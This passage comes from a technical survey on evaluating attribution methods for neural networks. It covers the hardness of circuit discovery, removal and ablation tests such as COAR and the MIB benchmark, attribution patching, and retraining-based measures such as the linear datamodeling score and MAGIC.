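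Changing the measured output can remove the gap. If the probability of the right label is an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of the number of related reviews, its log-odds are exactly linear in that number, and the scores add up. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels to a similar quantity, the margin between the right label and the highest-scoring wrong label, which may be one reason their predictions worked. This fails for a hard threshold, where the log-odds jump between minus and plus infinity.

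Saunshi and colleagues also give a reason to expect additive predictions to work in general. If two overlapping random training sets usually produce similar outputs, the coefficients for larger groups of training examples can't be large. For almost half of the 1,000 images they tested, they estimated that the best linear fit had a squared error of less than a tenth of the output's squared size. But squared size includes the average output, so the relative error is also small for an image that every model classifies with the same confidence, even though there is almost nothing to attribute.

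*MAGIC* also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's importance weight changes the slope of the output only slightly. Otherwise, according to *MAGIC*, no additive method predicts well. This seems too broad, because an output could vary wildly between weights of 0 and 1 and still be additive at 0 and 1. Influence functions fail when training is not smooth because they rely on the slope, but datamodels need not fail, since they use only the outputs of retrained models. Smoothness also does not guarantee that an additive method will work. The toy function is smooth, yet no additive score fits all its values.

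Developers can often make training smoother, within limits. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), a study of data attribution, reports results from adding a small constant to the optimiser of an 86-million-parameter model. Without the constant, some attribution scores were not finite. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, but at 10⁻⁴ the model no longer learned arithmetic.

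### The cost of finding a circuit

For components, the best-known negative results concern computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied searches for groups of neurons in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made of plain layers of neurons. Their main results for a given input, or a given set of inputs, are these:

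| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output by itself? | NP-complete |
| Can ablating at most *u* neurons change the output? | NP-complete |
| Can patching at most *k* neurons produce another input's output? | NP-complete |
| Does the output survive the ablation of any *k* neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete, but manageable for a small group |
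| Which circuit gives the same output and contains one known neuron whose removal changes it? | polynomial time |

An algorithm takes polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no such algorithm unless P = NP, and whether P = NP is unknown. Each proof translates a known hard problem into a network, so that a fast method for finding the circuit would also solve the original problem quickly.

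The NP-complete searches are not easy in general, even for shallow networks. Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't make them easy either, because Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit. It is even harder to find a circuit that matches the network on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difficulty helps explain why some circuits look faithful on test data but fail elsewhere.

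A simple procedure solves the problem in the last row of the table. It removes neurons from the whole network one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the change still gives the original output, and the neuron whose removal caused the change is essential to that circuit, though other neurons in it may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which deletes connections one at a time, often finds something useful because it is well suited to this easier problem.

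These are worst-case results, and trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies circuit discovery with provable guarantees. Hardness doesn't rule out such guarantees, since a method can certify the circuit it returns without guaranteeing that the circuit is the smallest or that the search will be fast.

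The hardness results also don't apply to scoring single neurons, because ablating each one takes only one forward pass. Searching for sets of neurons is hard, and so is searching for sets of input features. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of input values that guarantees an output is hard even for a network with one hidden layer. For training data, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* points out that additive scores reduce the search for the most influential group to sorting, but sorting ignores interactions and counts near-duplicates more than once.

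Unlimited computing power would let a user find the smallest circuit by trying every one, but it would not help them decide between two models with identical attribution scores.

### Asking the model directly

Günther and colleagues still consider explanations reasonable heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where a wrong conclusion does little harm. For high-stakes decisions, they want explanations to come with information about the model's complexity or stability. This information is easy to supply for a shallow tree and much harder for a large network.

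Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question before querying the model. To find out whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, for example, one can change the watermark many times and record the outputs. If the watermark covers ten pixels and the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

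The same approach works for components. It takes the most compute for training data, where each query requires a training run, so users depend most on attribution scores there.

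## Removal tests on trained models

Theorems limit what attribution scores can show about models in general. For one particular model, researchers can check the scores directly by removing features or components and recording what happens. Each check takes only a forward pass, so they can run thousands. The tests follow three main designs:

- **Deletion and retention curves.** A deletion test removes the highest-scoring elements first and tracks how fast the output falls. A retention test keeps only the highest-scoring elements and tracks how fast the output recovers as more return.
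- **Unseen ablations.** Researchers remove random sets of elements that they did not use to compute the scores, predict each output by adding up scores, and compare the predictions with the real outputs.
- **Planted ground truth.** Researchers build the data so that they know which elements matter, and compare the scores with that answer.

The curves test only the ranking of the elements, and the best ranking can depend on how many elements the test removes. For example, let *v* be 1 if *a* is present, plus 4 if *b*, *c* or both are present. Leave-one-out scores *a*, *b* and *c* as 1, 0 and 0, while their Shapley values are 1, 2 and 2.

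| Ranking | Output after deleting 0, 1, 2, 3 elements | Output when keeping 0, 1, 2, 3 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (*a*, *b*, *c*) | 5, 4, 4, 0 | 0, 1, 5, 5 |
| Shapley (*b*, *c*, *a*) | 5, 5, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 4, 5 |

Leave-one-out does better when the test deletes one element, and the Shapley ranking does better when it deletes two. The retention test gives the opposite result. The Shapley ranking has the better area under the curve in both tests, but the area doesn't show that the better method depends on how many elements are deleted or kept.

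### Zeroing features or adding noise

Han and colleagues ran deletion tests on the methods they had fitted into their local function approximation framework. For 100 test points, they took the features that each method ranked highest, either set them to zero or added Gaussian noise to them, and measured how much the prediction changed. They repeated the test with the lowest-ranked features, where the prediction should change little if the method is good.

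LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best when the test replaced features with zeros, while SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients did best when it added noise. This pattern held for both datasets, for simple and complex models, and for high-ranked and low-ranked features.

Even in a linear model, which feature matters more can depend on the test. Suppose one feature has a coefficient of 5 and a value of 0.1, and another has a coefficient of 1 and a value of 2. Setting each to zero changes the output by 0.5 and 2 respectively, so the second feature matters more. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each typically changes the output by about 5 and 1, so the first matters more. Gradient × input gives 0.5 and 2, which matches the first test, and the plain gradient gives 5 and 1, which matches the second. Each method ranks the features wrongly for the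 other test.

This also explains why Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, which both multiply by the feature's value, did well when features were set to zero, although the framework describes them with continuous noise. Han and colleagues conclude that the choice of perturbation in a test determines which methods perform well. A user can therefore use a deletion test to find which method suits a particular kind of removal, but still has to decide which kind matters.

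### Sanity checks and what followed

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues instead replaced a trained network's weights with random values and checked whether its heat maps changed. Maps from plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant, barely did. Maps that depend so little on the trained weights provide little information about what the network learned.

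The check can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't show that a method is good. A method that randomly scrambled the correct scores would pass, because its maps would also change with the weights.

A year later, Hooker and colleagues added retraining to the deletion test. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, retrained the network, and measured the loss of accuracy. Several popular attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. Retraining lets the network adapt to the missing pixels, but it also produces a separate model, and results from a separate model trained without a feature are weak evidence about the original network.

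In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) cite a review that counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality, and several studies that found many of the common ones unreliable or unstable. They argue that the underlying problem is the lack of a known correct answer.

### Planted ground truth

Planting a feature in the training data doesn't guarantee the model will use it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. An explanation of the model should identify the features that influence its prediction, even when the model shouldn't rely on them.

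Earlier planted tests often missed this distinction. Some researchers generated tables of data from a formula and treated the formula's weights as the correct scores, regardless of what the trained model had learned. Those weights also describe a feature's overall importance, not its importance for one prediction. Other researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds, or made mosaics of images from several classes, and checked whether the explanation highlighted the right region. A method could pass that test even if the sizes of its scores were badly wrong.

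Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds made of separate parts, such as beaks and wings, some of which determine the bird's class. A program draws each bird, so it can draw the same bird without wings, leaving no grey patch or blurred edge. A part's true score is the model's output for the whole bird minus its output for the bird without that part.

They extended the approach from colour images to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They then tested nine widely used methods and found significant limitations in them.

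However, this ground truth is a leave-one-out score, so occlusion would match it exactly if it removed the same parts in the same way. If either the beak or the wings alone were enough for the model to recognise a species, both would have a ground-truth score of zero, and a method that credited each of them would score worse. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, so it would differ from this ground truth even without errors. Some of the shortcomings may therefore be differences in definition. Removing parts cleanly is still an advance over covering them with grey squares, and researchers could also use it to calculate true Shapley values, since a bird has few parts.

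### COAR and unseen ablations

The largest tests of component scores use unseen ablations. Shah and colleagues fitted COAR, a linear model that predicts the effects of ablating components, on three image classifiers and two language models. They then ablated new random sets of components and measured each model's output, defined as the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. For each test example, they calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, then averaged the correlations over examples.

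| Model and data | Components | Share ablated | Ablations used for fitting | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 | above all four baselines |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
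| Phi-2, yes/no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten vectors | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

"Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation" compares COAR with four other methods on three image classifiers. One is leave-one-out, and another multiplies the gradient by the change in a component's weights, which approximates leave-one-out. The other two, neuron conductance and internal influence, adapt Integrated Gradients to components inside a network. COAR did best on all three classifiers. On the ResNet-50, its correlation was 0.65, and leave-one-out came second with 0.34. Neuron conductance and internal influence had low correlations throughout.

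COAR used more computation than leave-one-out, which needs only one forward pass per component. But Shah and colleagues found that COAR still beat leave-one-out on the ResNet-50 with a fifth of the samples, which took 20,000 passes compared with 22,720 for leave-one-out.

More importantly, the test resembles COAR's training. Ablating 5% of the ResNet-50's filters switches off 1,136 at once, and COAR was fitted to ablations of that size. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one filter from an intact network, so it misses the importance of two filters that can replace each other. A random ablation sometimes removes both. If the test removed one filter at a time, leave-one-out would be perfect, because its scores would be the same effects that the test measures.

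Shah and colleagues found that COAR predicts better when the test ablates a share of filters close to the share ablated in fitting. They fitted it to the ResNet-50 twice, once with 5% of filters ablated and once with 10%. The 5% version predicted small ablations better, and the 10% version predicted large ones better. But the effect was gradual, and on the ResNet-18 COAR's correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when the test ablated 15% of filters instead of the 10% used in fitting.

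### Removing what the scores select

Random ablations show whether scores are accurate on average, but people usually want to remove particular components, so Shah and colleagues also used COAR's scores to edit models. They compared each component's scores on a few target examples with its scores on reference examples, then ablated the components whose scores differed most.

One edit also serves as a test with a known answer, because the flaw it corrects was deliberately planted in the training data. A ResNet-18 was trained on images in which half of the airplanes carried a small blue square. Adding the square to test images then cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. Ten pairs of images, with and without the square, were used to choose 25 filters to ablate. Ablating them raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than one percentage point.

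Other edits worked on behaviour that nobody had planted:

- Ablating three filters of the ResNet-50 changed one wrong label, "keyboard", to the correct "ballpoint pen". They could correct every misclassified ImageNet validation image in this way, one image at a time, with a typical loss of at most 0.2% in accuracy.
- Ablating eight filters cut accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left other classes nearly unchanged.
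- In a model that classified hair colour in photos of celebrities, ablating 26 filters raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 47% to 85%. Overall test accuracy fell by 5%.

These results support the claim that the scores identify components with specific effects more strongly than the correlations do, because a few badly chosen filters would have ruined the edit. They don't show that each ablated filter has only one function. When Shah and colleagues looked up the highest-scoring images for individual filters, the images for some filters shared a clear theme, such as purple flowers or watch faces, while those for others were unrelated.

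### What attribution patching misses

In larger models, researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the results of activation patching from gradients. Kramár and colleagues found it significantly better than several other approximations. They also identified two situations in which it gives an important component a score near zero.

The first problem is saturated attention, which can make the gradient underestimate the effect of patching. Suppose an attention head's raw scores for two words are 7 and 0, so the first word gets 99.9% of its attention. If patching lowers the 7 to 0, that share falls to 50%. But the slope at 7 is only about 0.0009, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.6 percentage points instead of 49.9. The remedy is to recalculate the attention shares exactly when patching their inputs, and to use the gradient only for the later steps.

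The other problem is that a component's direct and indirect effects can cancel. A component may raise the output by 5 directly and lower it by 4 through later components, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient estimate of the second effect is 4.9, the total is only 0.1, although both estimates were close. Kramár and colleagues randomly switch off parts of the backward pass so that the two effects don't always cancel. They call the method with both changes AtP\*.

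One removal test estimates what the attribution scores have missed. It sets aside the high-scoring components, patches random groups of the rest, and uses the results to put a statistical limit on the size of any undetected effect. The test is practical for large models because it doesn't need a complete list of correct scores.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a more general correction. The method scores all heads with attribution patching, then adds a second-order term only for those whose estimates look unreliable. This should help where the output curves gently between the two activations. It would help little with the saturated head above, where a second-order term raises the predicted fall only from 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Recalculating the attention shares seems better for that head.

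### How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores circuits

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which provides a common test for methods that locate circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition based on it. The benchmark's circuit track uses retention curves. A method ranks the components, or the connections between them, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on, up to 100%. It replaces the activity of the rest with activity from a second prompt that has a different answer.

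At each size, the benchmark measures how much more weight the model gives the original answer than the other one. It scales this difference so that the full model gets 1 and a completely patched model gets 0. The method's score is the area under the curve of these values across sizes. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and completing sentences with the right name. The benchmark uses four language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

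In its original comparison, *MIB* found that attribution methods and mask learning located circuits better than the alternatives. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) has since taken first place using a new form of mask learning, with an average score of 5.6 to the runner-up's 1.95.

A circuit that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would have a faithfulness score of about 1. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that reduce the preference for the right answer. For example, if some components add 8 to the preference and others subtract 6, the full model has a preference of 2. A circuit with only the helpful components has a preference of 8, so its faithfulness is 8/2, or 4. On one GPT-2 task, the winning method scored 10.59. Its circuits have a far stronger preference for the right answer than the full model does, so "faithfulness"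 is a misleading name for this score.

Arora and colleagues point out this flaw themselves, along with another. Circuit sizes from 50% to 100% of the model account for half of the area, so the score is a poor measure of small circuits, which researchers usually want. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25. They therefore added a second measure, compactness, which counts how often a circuit's output favors the right answer and gives small circuits more weight.

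### Matryoshka attribution

Earlier mask learning usually trained a mask for one circuit size. Matryoshka attribution learns a single ranking for all sizes, like a set of nested dolls. It gives every component a score of 0 and then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a random budget *k*, the number of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to *k*, with higher values for higher scores.
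3. Run the model with each component's activity blended between the original and the second prompt, according to its mask value.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the scores so that the model prefers the original answer more strongly.

Arora and colleagues prove that, with a simple optimiser, the average result of the first round is a weighted form of Integrated Gradients, shifted so that the scores average zero. For the toy function *v* = 2*a* + 6*abc*, the weighted averages before this shift are 3.8 for *a* and 1.8 for *b* and *c*, each between the Banzhaf and Shapley values. Zhang and colleagues' table would list this method under perturbation, but its first round is, on average, a gradient method. Later rounds move away from Integrated Gradients because they measure each component's effect when the other high-scoring components are mostly present.

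The later rounds matter a great deal. The table gives average scores over the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task, for rankings of whole components:

| Method | Benchmark score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one component, denoising | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Input × gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Patching one component, noising | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
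| Matryoshka without the later rounds | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Older mask learning (DBM) | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Of the two patching directions in the table, noising gives a useful ranking, while denoising does about as well as chance, as one would expect if the tasks need several components together.

Implementation also affects scores. Arora and colleagues describe input × gradient and attribution patching as the same method, yet on the same GPT-2 task they report 0.25 for input × gradient and 0.77 for attribution patching. AtP\* scored 0.80 on that task and was also close to ordinary attribution patching elsewhere. Its corrections therefore made little difference on this benchmark, which doesn't directly measure how many important components a method misses.

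As with COAR, the winning method's training objective was very close to the test. Arora and colleagues maximise the preference for the original answer while patching the components outside the circuit, and the benchmark measures the same preference under the same kind of patching. They also trained a version in the other direction, patching the top components and rewarding a switch to the second answer. Each version did better on the measure that matched its direction.

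The choice of budgets has a similar effect. For circuits made of connections, the standard version draws all budgets with equal probability and scores 6.59 on the benchmark and 0.83 on compactness. Drawing small budgets more often lowers the benchmark score to 6.29 and raises compactness to 0.92. Integrated Gradients, an older method, scores only 1.61 on the benchmark but 0.94 on compactness. A researcher who wants a small circuit that still gives the right answer therefore has no reason to prefer the leaderboard's winner to Integrated Gradients.

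Matryoshka attribution seems to be better at this task, as well as better suited to the test. It beats the older mask-learning methods even though they also optimise the preference for the right answer. When Arora and colleagues trained a separate mask for each size, using about 50 times the compute, the older methods still did worse on average.

Comparing the rankings with a published circuit gives a partial check that is independent of the benchmark. In Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, head 9.6 is one of the heads that directly make the model more likely to output that name. Matryoshka attribution and the older mask-learning methods rank it highly, while Integrated Gradients and single-component patching rank it near the bottom, possibly because backup heads compensate for it. But nearly all the methods' rankings also conflict with the published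 circuit on head 11.2, one of its backup heads, so the circuit is not a perfect reference either.

### States the model never meets in use

A removal test measures both the loss of information and the side effects that Li and Janson call spoofing. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that COAR predicts the effect of pushing the network's activity outside its usual range. A high correlation therefore shows that the scores predict how the damaged network behaves, but not that the intact network relies on the same components to the same degree.

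Ablating 15% of components caused a large loss of accuracy in the two ResNets but not in the vision transformer. Scores from heavy ablations of a ResNet may mostly reflect a network that has stopped working, so Shah and colleagues ablated at most 10% of components.

Swapping in activity from another prompt is less disruptive, since each value is one that the component produces on a real input. But the combination of values can still be one that no real input would produce. For example, a circuit test may keep 1% of the components' activity from one prompt and take the other 99% from another.

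Testing the same scores with several kinds of removal helps to show how far a result depends on the kind used. Arora and colleagues repeated their experiments, setting activity to zero instead of swapping it. Matryoshka attribution, retrained for zeroing, still did well. The gradient methods that had been strong under swapping did much worse, and their ranking changed. AttnLRP, which passes credit backwards through the network by special rules, did much better than Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that needs less compute. Under swapping, the two had been almost equal, at 1.32 and 1.31.

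COAR gave a more reassuring result. Shah and colleagues fitted it to a ResNet-18 by halving the activity of components instead of removing it. The scores were similar to those from zeroing, and they also predicted the effects of setting components to zero. The results may differ because halving and zeroing both move a component's activity towards zero, while a swap moves it towards its value on the other prompt.

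## Retraining tests for training-data scores

Researchers can test feature and component scores with thousands of forward passes, but each test of a training-data score requires a training run. Deleting one review from a training set of 24,862 also usually changes an output less than changing the random seed does. Researchers therefore leave out large random groups of examples, retrain the model, and check whether the scores predict the new outputs.

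### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the standard test in 2023, along with TRAK. They saw problems with three alternatives. Inspecting the top-scoring examples is subjective, and a training photo that looks similar to the test photo may have had little influence on the model's output for it. Comparing scores with true leave-one-out effects or Shapley values takes too much computation for large models. Results from using the scores for another task, such as finding mislabelled data, may depend on the details of that task.

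Their test gives a linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one test example, it has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train models on each subset and record their average output for the test example.
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the training examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and true outputs.

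A method's LDS is an average over many test examples. Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each half of the training set, trained five models on each subset, and used 2,000 test examples. This takes 500 training runs, but the same models can test every method on every test example.

The LDS compares an attribution method's predictions with the outputs of retrained models. Zhang and colleagues' appendix loosely describes it as agreement with datamodels. The name can suggest this, but datamodels are one of the methods the LDS evaluates.

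A rank correlation ignores scale, so scores can have a perfect LDS and still be wrong about the size of every effect. For the toy function *v* = 2*a* + 6*abc*, leave-one-out scores predict 14, 14 and 12 for the subsets of two elements. The true outputs are 2, 2 and 0, yet the LDS is 1.

The test also covers only random deletions. Eshuijs and colleagues planted names in about 75 reviews, and a random half of their training set would nearly always contain between 20 and 55 of these. A method could have a high LDS on such subsets without predicting the effect of deleting all 75, which someone trying to remove the shortcut would want to know.

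### Training randomness

Two training runs on the same data can give different outputs, and no score for the data can explain that difference. *MAGIC* splits the squared error of a prediction *f̂* into two parts. If *f* is the output of a new training run, then, averaged over runs,

average of (*f̂* − *f*)² = (*f̂* − average *f*)² + variance of *f*.

The first part is the reducible error, which a better method could remove. The second is the irreducible error, which is the same for every method. For example, if half of all runs on a dataset give an output of 3 and half give 5, the best possible prediction is 4, and its squared error is still 1.

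Averaging several runs for each subset reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculated how far the remaining noise lowers the measured correlation. Let *κ* be the variance in output due to the random seed, divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. With *R* runs per subset,

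measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + *κ*/*R*).

This formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves similarly if the predictions and outputs are roughly normally distributed. Setting the true correlation to 1 gives the highest score that a perfect method could expect. The table uses Vary and colleagues' estimates of *κ* for a typical test example:

| Model and data | *κ* | Ceiling with one run per subset | Ceiling with five runs |
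|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 photos | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 articles | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, QNLI questions | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A measured correlation of 0.4 is therefore about half the maximum on CIFAR-10 and much less than half on QNLI, even with five runs per subset. Comparing methods on the same data is safer, because the noise lowers all their scores by the same factor.

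Training more models on each subset raises the ceiling on the score, but a fixed budget then covers fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead train as few as two models on each subset, use the difference between them to estimate the noise, and subtract it. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed this correction in 1904. Using it, Vary and colleagues could reproduce the usual five-run LDS with two to five times fewer training runs.

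With *M* subsets, the measured rank correlation differs from its true value *ρ* by 3(*τ* − *ρ*)/(*M* + 1) on average, where *τ* is Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement. Because *τ* is usually closer to zero than *ρ*, the measured LDS is usually too low, especially when *M* is small. For TRAK on CIFAR-10, a corrected estimate from 32 subsets was as accurate as an uncorrected one from 96.

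### Influence functions, datamodels and TRAK

The early results favoured methods that retrain. Ilyas and colleagues tested datamodels on new random subsets of CIFAR-10, training 100 models on each subset to average out the noise. The predictions matched the average outputs almost perfectly, and the match also held for individual test photos. But this test gives datamodels an advantage because it uses the same kind of random subsets they were fitted on. The tests of COAR give it a similar advantage.

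Park and colleagues then compared datamodels with methods that need only one or a few trained models. Influence functions predict the results of retraining well for simple models such as logistic regression, but they did poorly on neural networks. TracIn and similarity between internal representations did poorly there too. TRAK did about as well as datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. Of the methods compared with datamodels, only TRAK produced scores that correlated with datamodel scores.

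Influence functions have improved since then, but not enough to close the gap. In Vary and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models had an LDS of 0.46. The ceiling in that setting is about 0.96, so training randomness explains very little of the shortfall.

### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom) removes the irreducible error by using single-model attribution, which predicts how one particular model would have behaved if trained on different data. Earlier methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. In single-model attribution, the experimenter fixes the starting weights, the order of the batches and every other source of randomness, so the data alone determine the output.

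A method that perfectly predicted the results of single training runs would also solve the older problem of predicting the average result, since its predictions could be averaged over many seeds. The reverse is not true, because the average doesn't determine the result of any one run.

MAGIC treats the output *f* as a function of **w**, the list of the training examples' importance weights, and approximates it by a straight line from the full training set, where every weight is 1:

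*f̂*(**w**) = *f*(**1**) + ∇*f*(**1**) · (**w** − **1**).

The gradient ∇*f*(**1**) is the influence function. Unlike Koh and Liang's formula, MAGIC doesn't need training to have reached a minimum, because it differentiates through every training step that actually took place. It uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which works backwards:

1. Calculate how the output changes with the network's final weights.
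2. Go back one training step. For each example in that batch, calculate how its importance weight affected the output through this step.
3. Convert the derivative from step 1 into a derivative with respect to the network's weights before the step.
4. Repeat until the start of training, then add up each example's contributions.

For example, the model that gives every film the same rating starts at 0 and moves halfway to each training rating, first 2 and then 6, so its rating goes from 0 to 1 to 3.5. The last step moves the rating by 2.5, which is the influence of the 6. That step also halves the effect of the earlier step, so the derivative passed back is ½. The 2 moved the rating by 1, so its influence on the final rating is ½. TracIn records only the immediate effect of each step and would give the 2 an influence of 1.

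Deleting either rating alone changes the result by exactly the predicted amount. Deleting both lowers it by 3.5, but the two influences add up to only 3. The two effects interact, and a linear approximation can't represent that interaction.

Going backwards through training requires the state of the network at every step, and storing all of these states would take too much memory for a long run. REPLAY stores a number of states proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps and recomputes the others as needed. In practice, one backward pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

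The derivative is useful only if training is smooth, and many standard training routines are not. One remedy is to change the optimiser. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it can also be enough to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the starting point. The scores then leave out whatever the model learned from the data in those first steps.

### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

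*MAGIC* tests its method by dropping random parts of the training set and retraining with the same seed. With 1% dropped, the method's LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The paper also fine-tunes Gemma-2B, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, on about 300,000 examples of instructions and answers. MAGIC's LDS there was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, while the other two methods were off by a factor of ten or more.

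The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 is hard to interpret because the test favours MAGIC in two ways. First, it uses a single seed, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC were designed to predict average behaviour, so even a perfect version of either could score lower. Second, it removes little data, so the training sets stay close to the full set, where MAGIC takes its derivative. Park and colleagues trained on only half of the data. MAGIC's accuracy falls as the dropped share rises towards 20%, as expected of a linear approximation at one point. Its LDS is therefore not directly comparable with the older results for TRAK and datamodels.

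The 0.96 is still impressive because it shows that, for small random deletions, a linear score can describe a neural network's training almost completely. Poor results from earlier influence functions must therefore come largely from their approximations, or from a mismatch between what they estimate and what the test measures, rather than from a general failure of additive scores.

Later measurements were slightly lower for CIFAR-10. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks and found an average LDS of 0.91 with 1% of the data dropped and 0.78 with 5% dropped. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 in both cases. The linear approximation probably worked better for the language model because fine-tuning took only 256 small steps from a fixed starting point,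 while the image networks trained from scratch for 2,000 steps. Ilyas co-wrote this paper and those on datamodels and TRAK, so it isn't an independent replication.

MAGIC is hard to place in Zhang and colleagues' classification because it fits all three families. It computes a gradient and uses it to build a linear model of the output, to predict the effect of removing data. This problem goes away if the classification lists what a method estimates separately from how it estimates it. MAGIC would then be listed as estimating the effect of removal, using a gradient.

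### Further training when only the final model is available

MAGIC and the LDS both require repeating the original training, which a person who downloads a finished model usually can't do. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that such a user should ask instead how sensitive the finished model is to each training example.

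Their standard for answering it is further training. Starting from the final weights, they train a little longer on all the data, and separately train a little longer without example *i*. The score of *i* is

average over seeds of (output after further training without *i* − output after further training on everything).

The second term is necessary because developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the output would drift during further training even if nobody removed any data.

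Wei and colleagues show that several gradient methods approximate this score. They assume that further training changes the weights only slightly, by Δ, and replace the training loss *R* with its Taylor expansion plus a damping term:

*R* + ∇*R* · Δ + ½ Δᵀ*H*Δ + (*λ*/2)‖Δ‖².

If we drop the term with the Hessian *H*, the best change is Δ = −∇*R*/*λ*. Leaving out example *i* alters Δ by ∇*L*ᵢ/*λ*, where *L*ᵢ is the loss on that example. The dot product of this alteration with the gradient of the test output is GradDot, up to the constant 1/*λ*. If we keep the Hessian term, the same steps give the damped influence function. EK-FAC and the single-model version of TRAK follow from further approximations to *H*. The derivation doesn't require a convex loss or a model at its minimum, although the usual formulas leave out a correction for models that haven't reached a minimum.

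Wei and colleagues then compared the scores from eight methods with the effects of actual further training on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. They left out each of 50 or 100 training examples in turn and averaged over 100 seeds. GradDot and the similar Grad-Cos often matched the effects well at first, but less well as further training continued. Influence-function methods were steadier, but never matched as well as GradDot did at its best. DataInf, which is meant to use second-order information, gave nearly the same scores as GradDot.

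GradDot's early success follows almost directly from the mathematics, since GradDot is the first-order term of the quantity that the test measures. The results for CIFAR-10 and SST-2 are more informative, and none of the methods matched further training well on those datasets. Wei and colleagues suggest that gradient methods are better suited to this setting than to predicting retraining. The derivation supports this, but the experiments give little reason to rely on the scores for images and text.

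Further training measures sensitivity, which also differs from contribution. Like GradDot at the final weights, it gives a score near zero to a planted review that the finished classifier already fits well, even if that review helped teach the shortcut. It therefore can't replace retraining for finding where a behaviour came from. It also still requires the training data, which many developers of open models don't publish.

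### Sharing backward passes among test examples

MAGIC's computation time grows with the number of outputs to explain. On CIFAR-10, one test photo takes about 15 minutes on a single GPU, so 2,000 photos would take about three weeks. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times longer for the first photo but add very little time for each additional one, so they are faster beyond roughly 100 photos.

Chen and colleagues reduce the number of backward passes by explaining several outputs at once. Differentiation is linear, so running REPLAY on the sum of two outputs returns the sum of their influence scores with no extra computation. The sum doesn't give each output's own scores, but one extra forward pass through training measures how closely each output's scores align with the combined scores. After measuring several combinations, they estimate each output's scores as the closest mixture of the combined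 scores.

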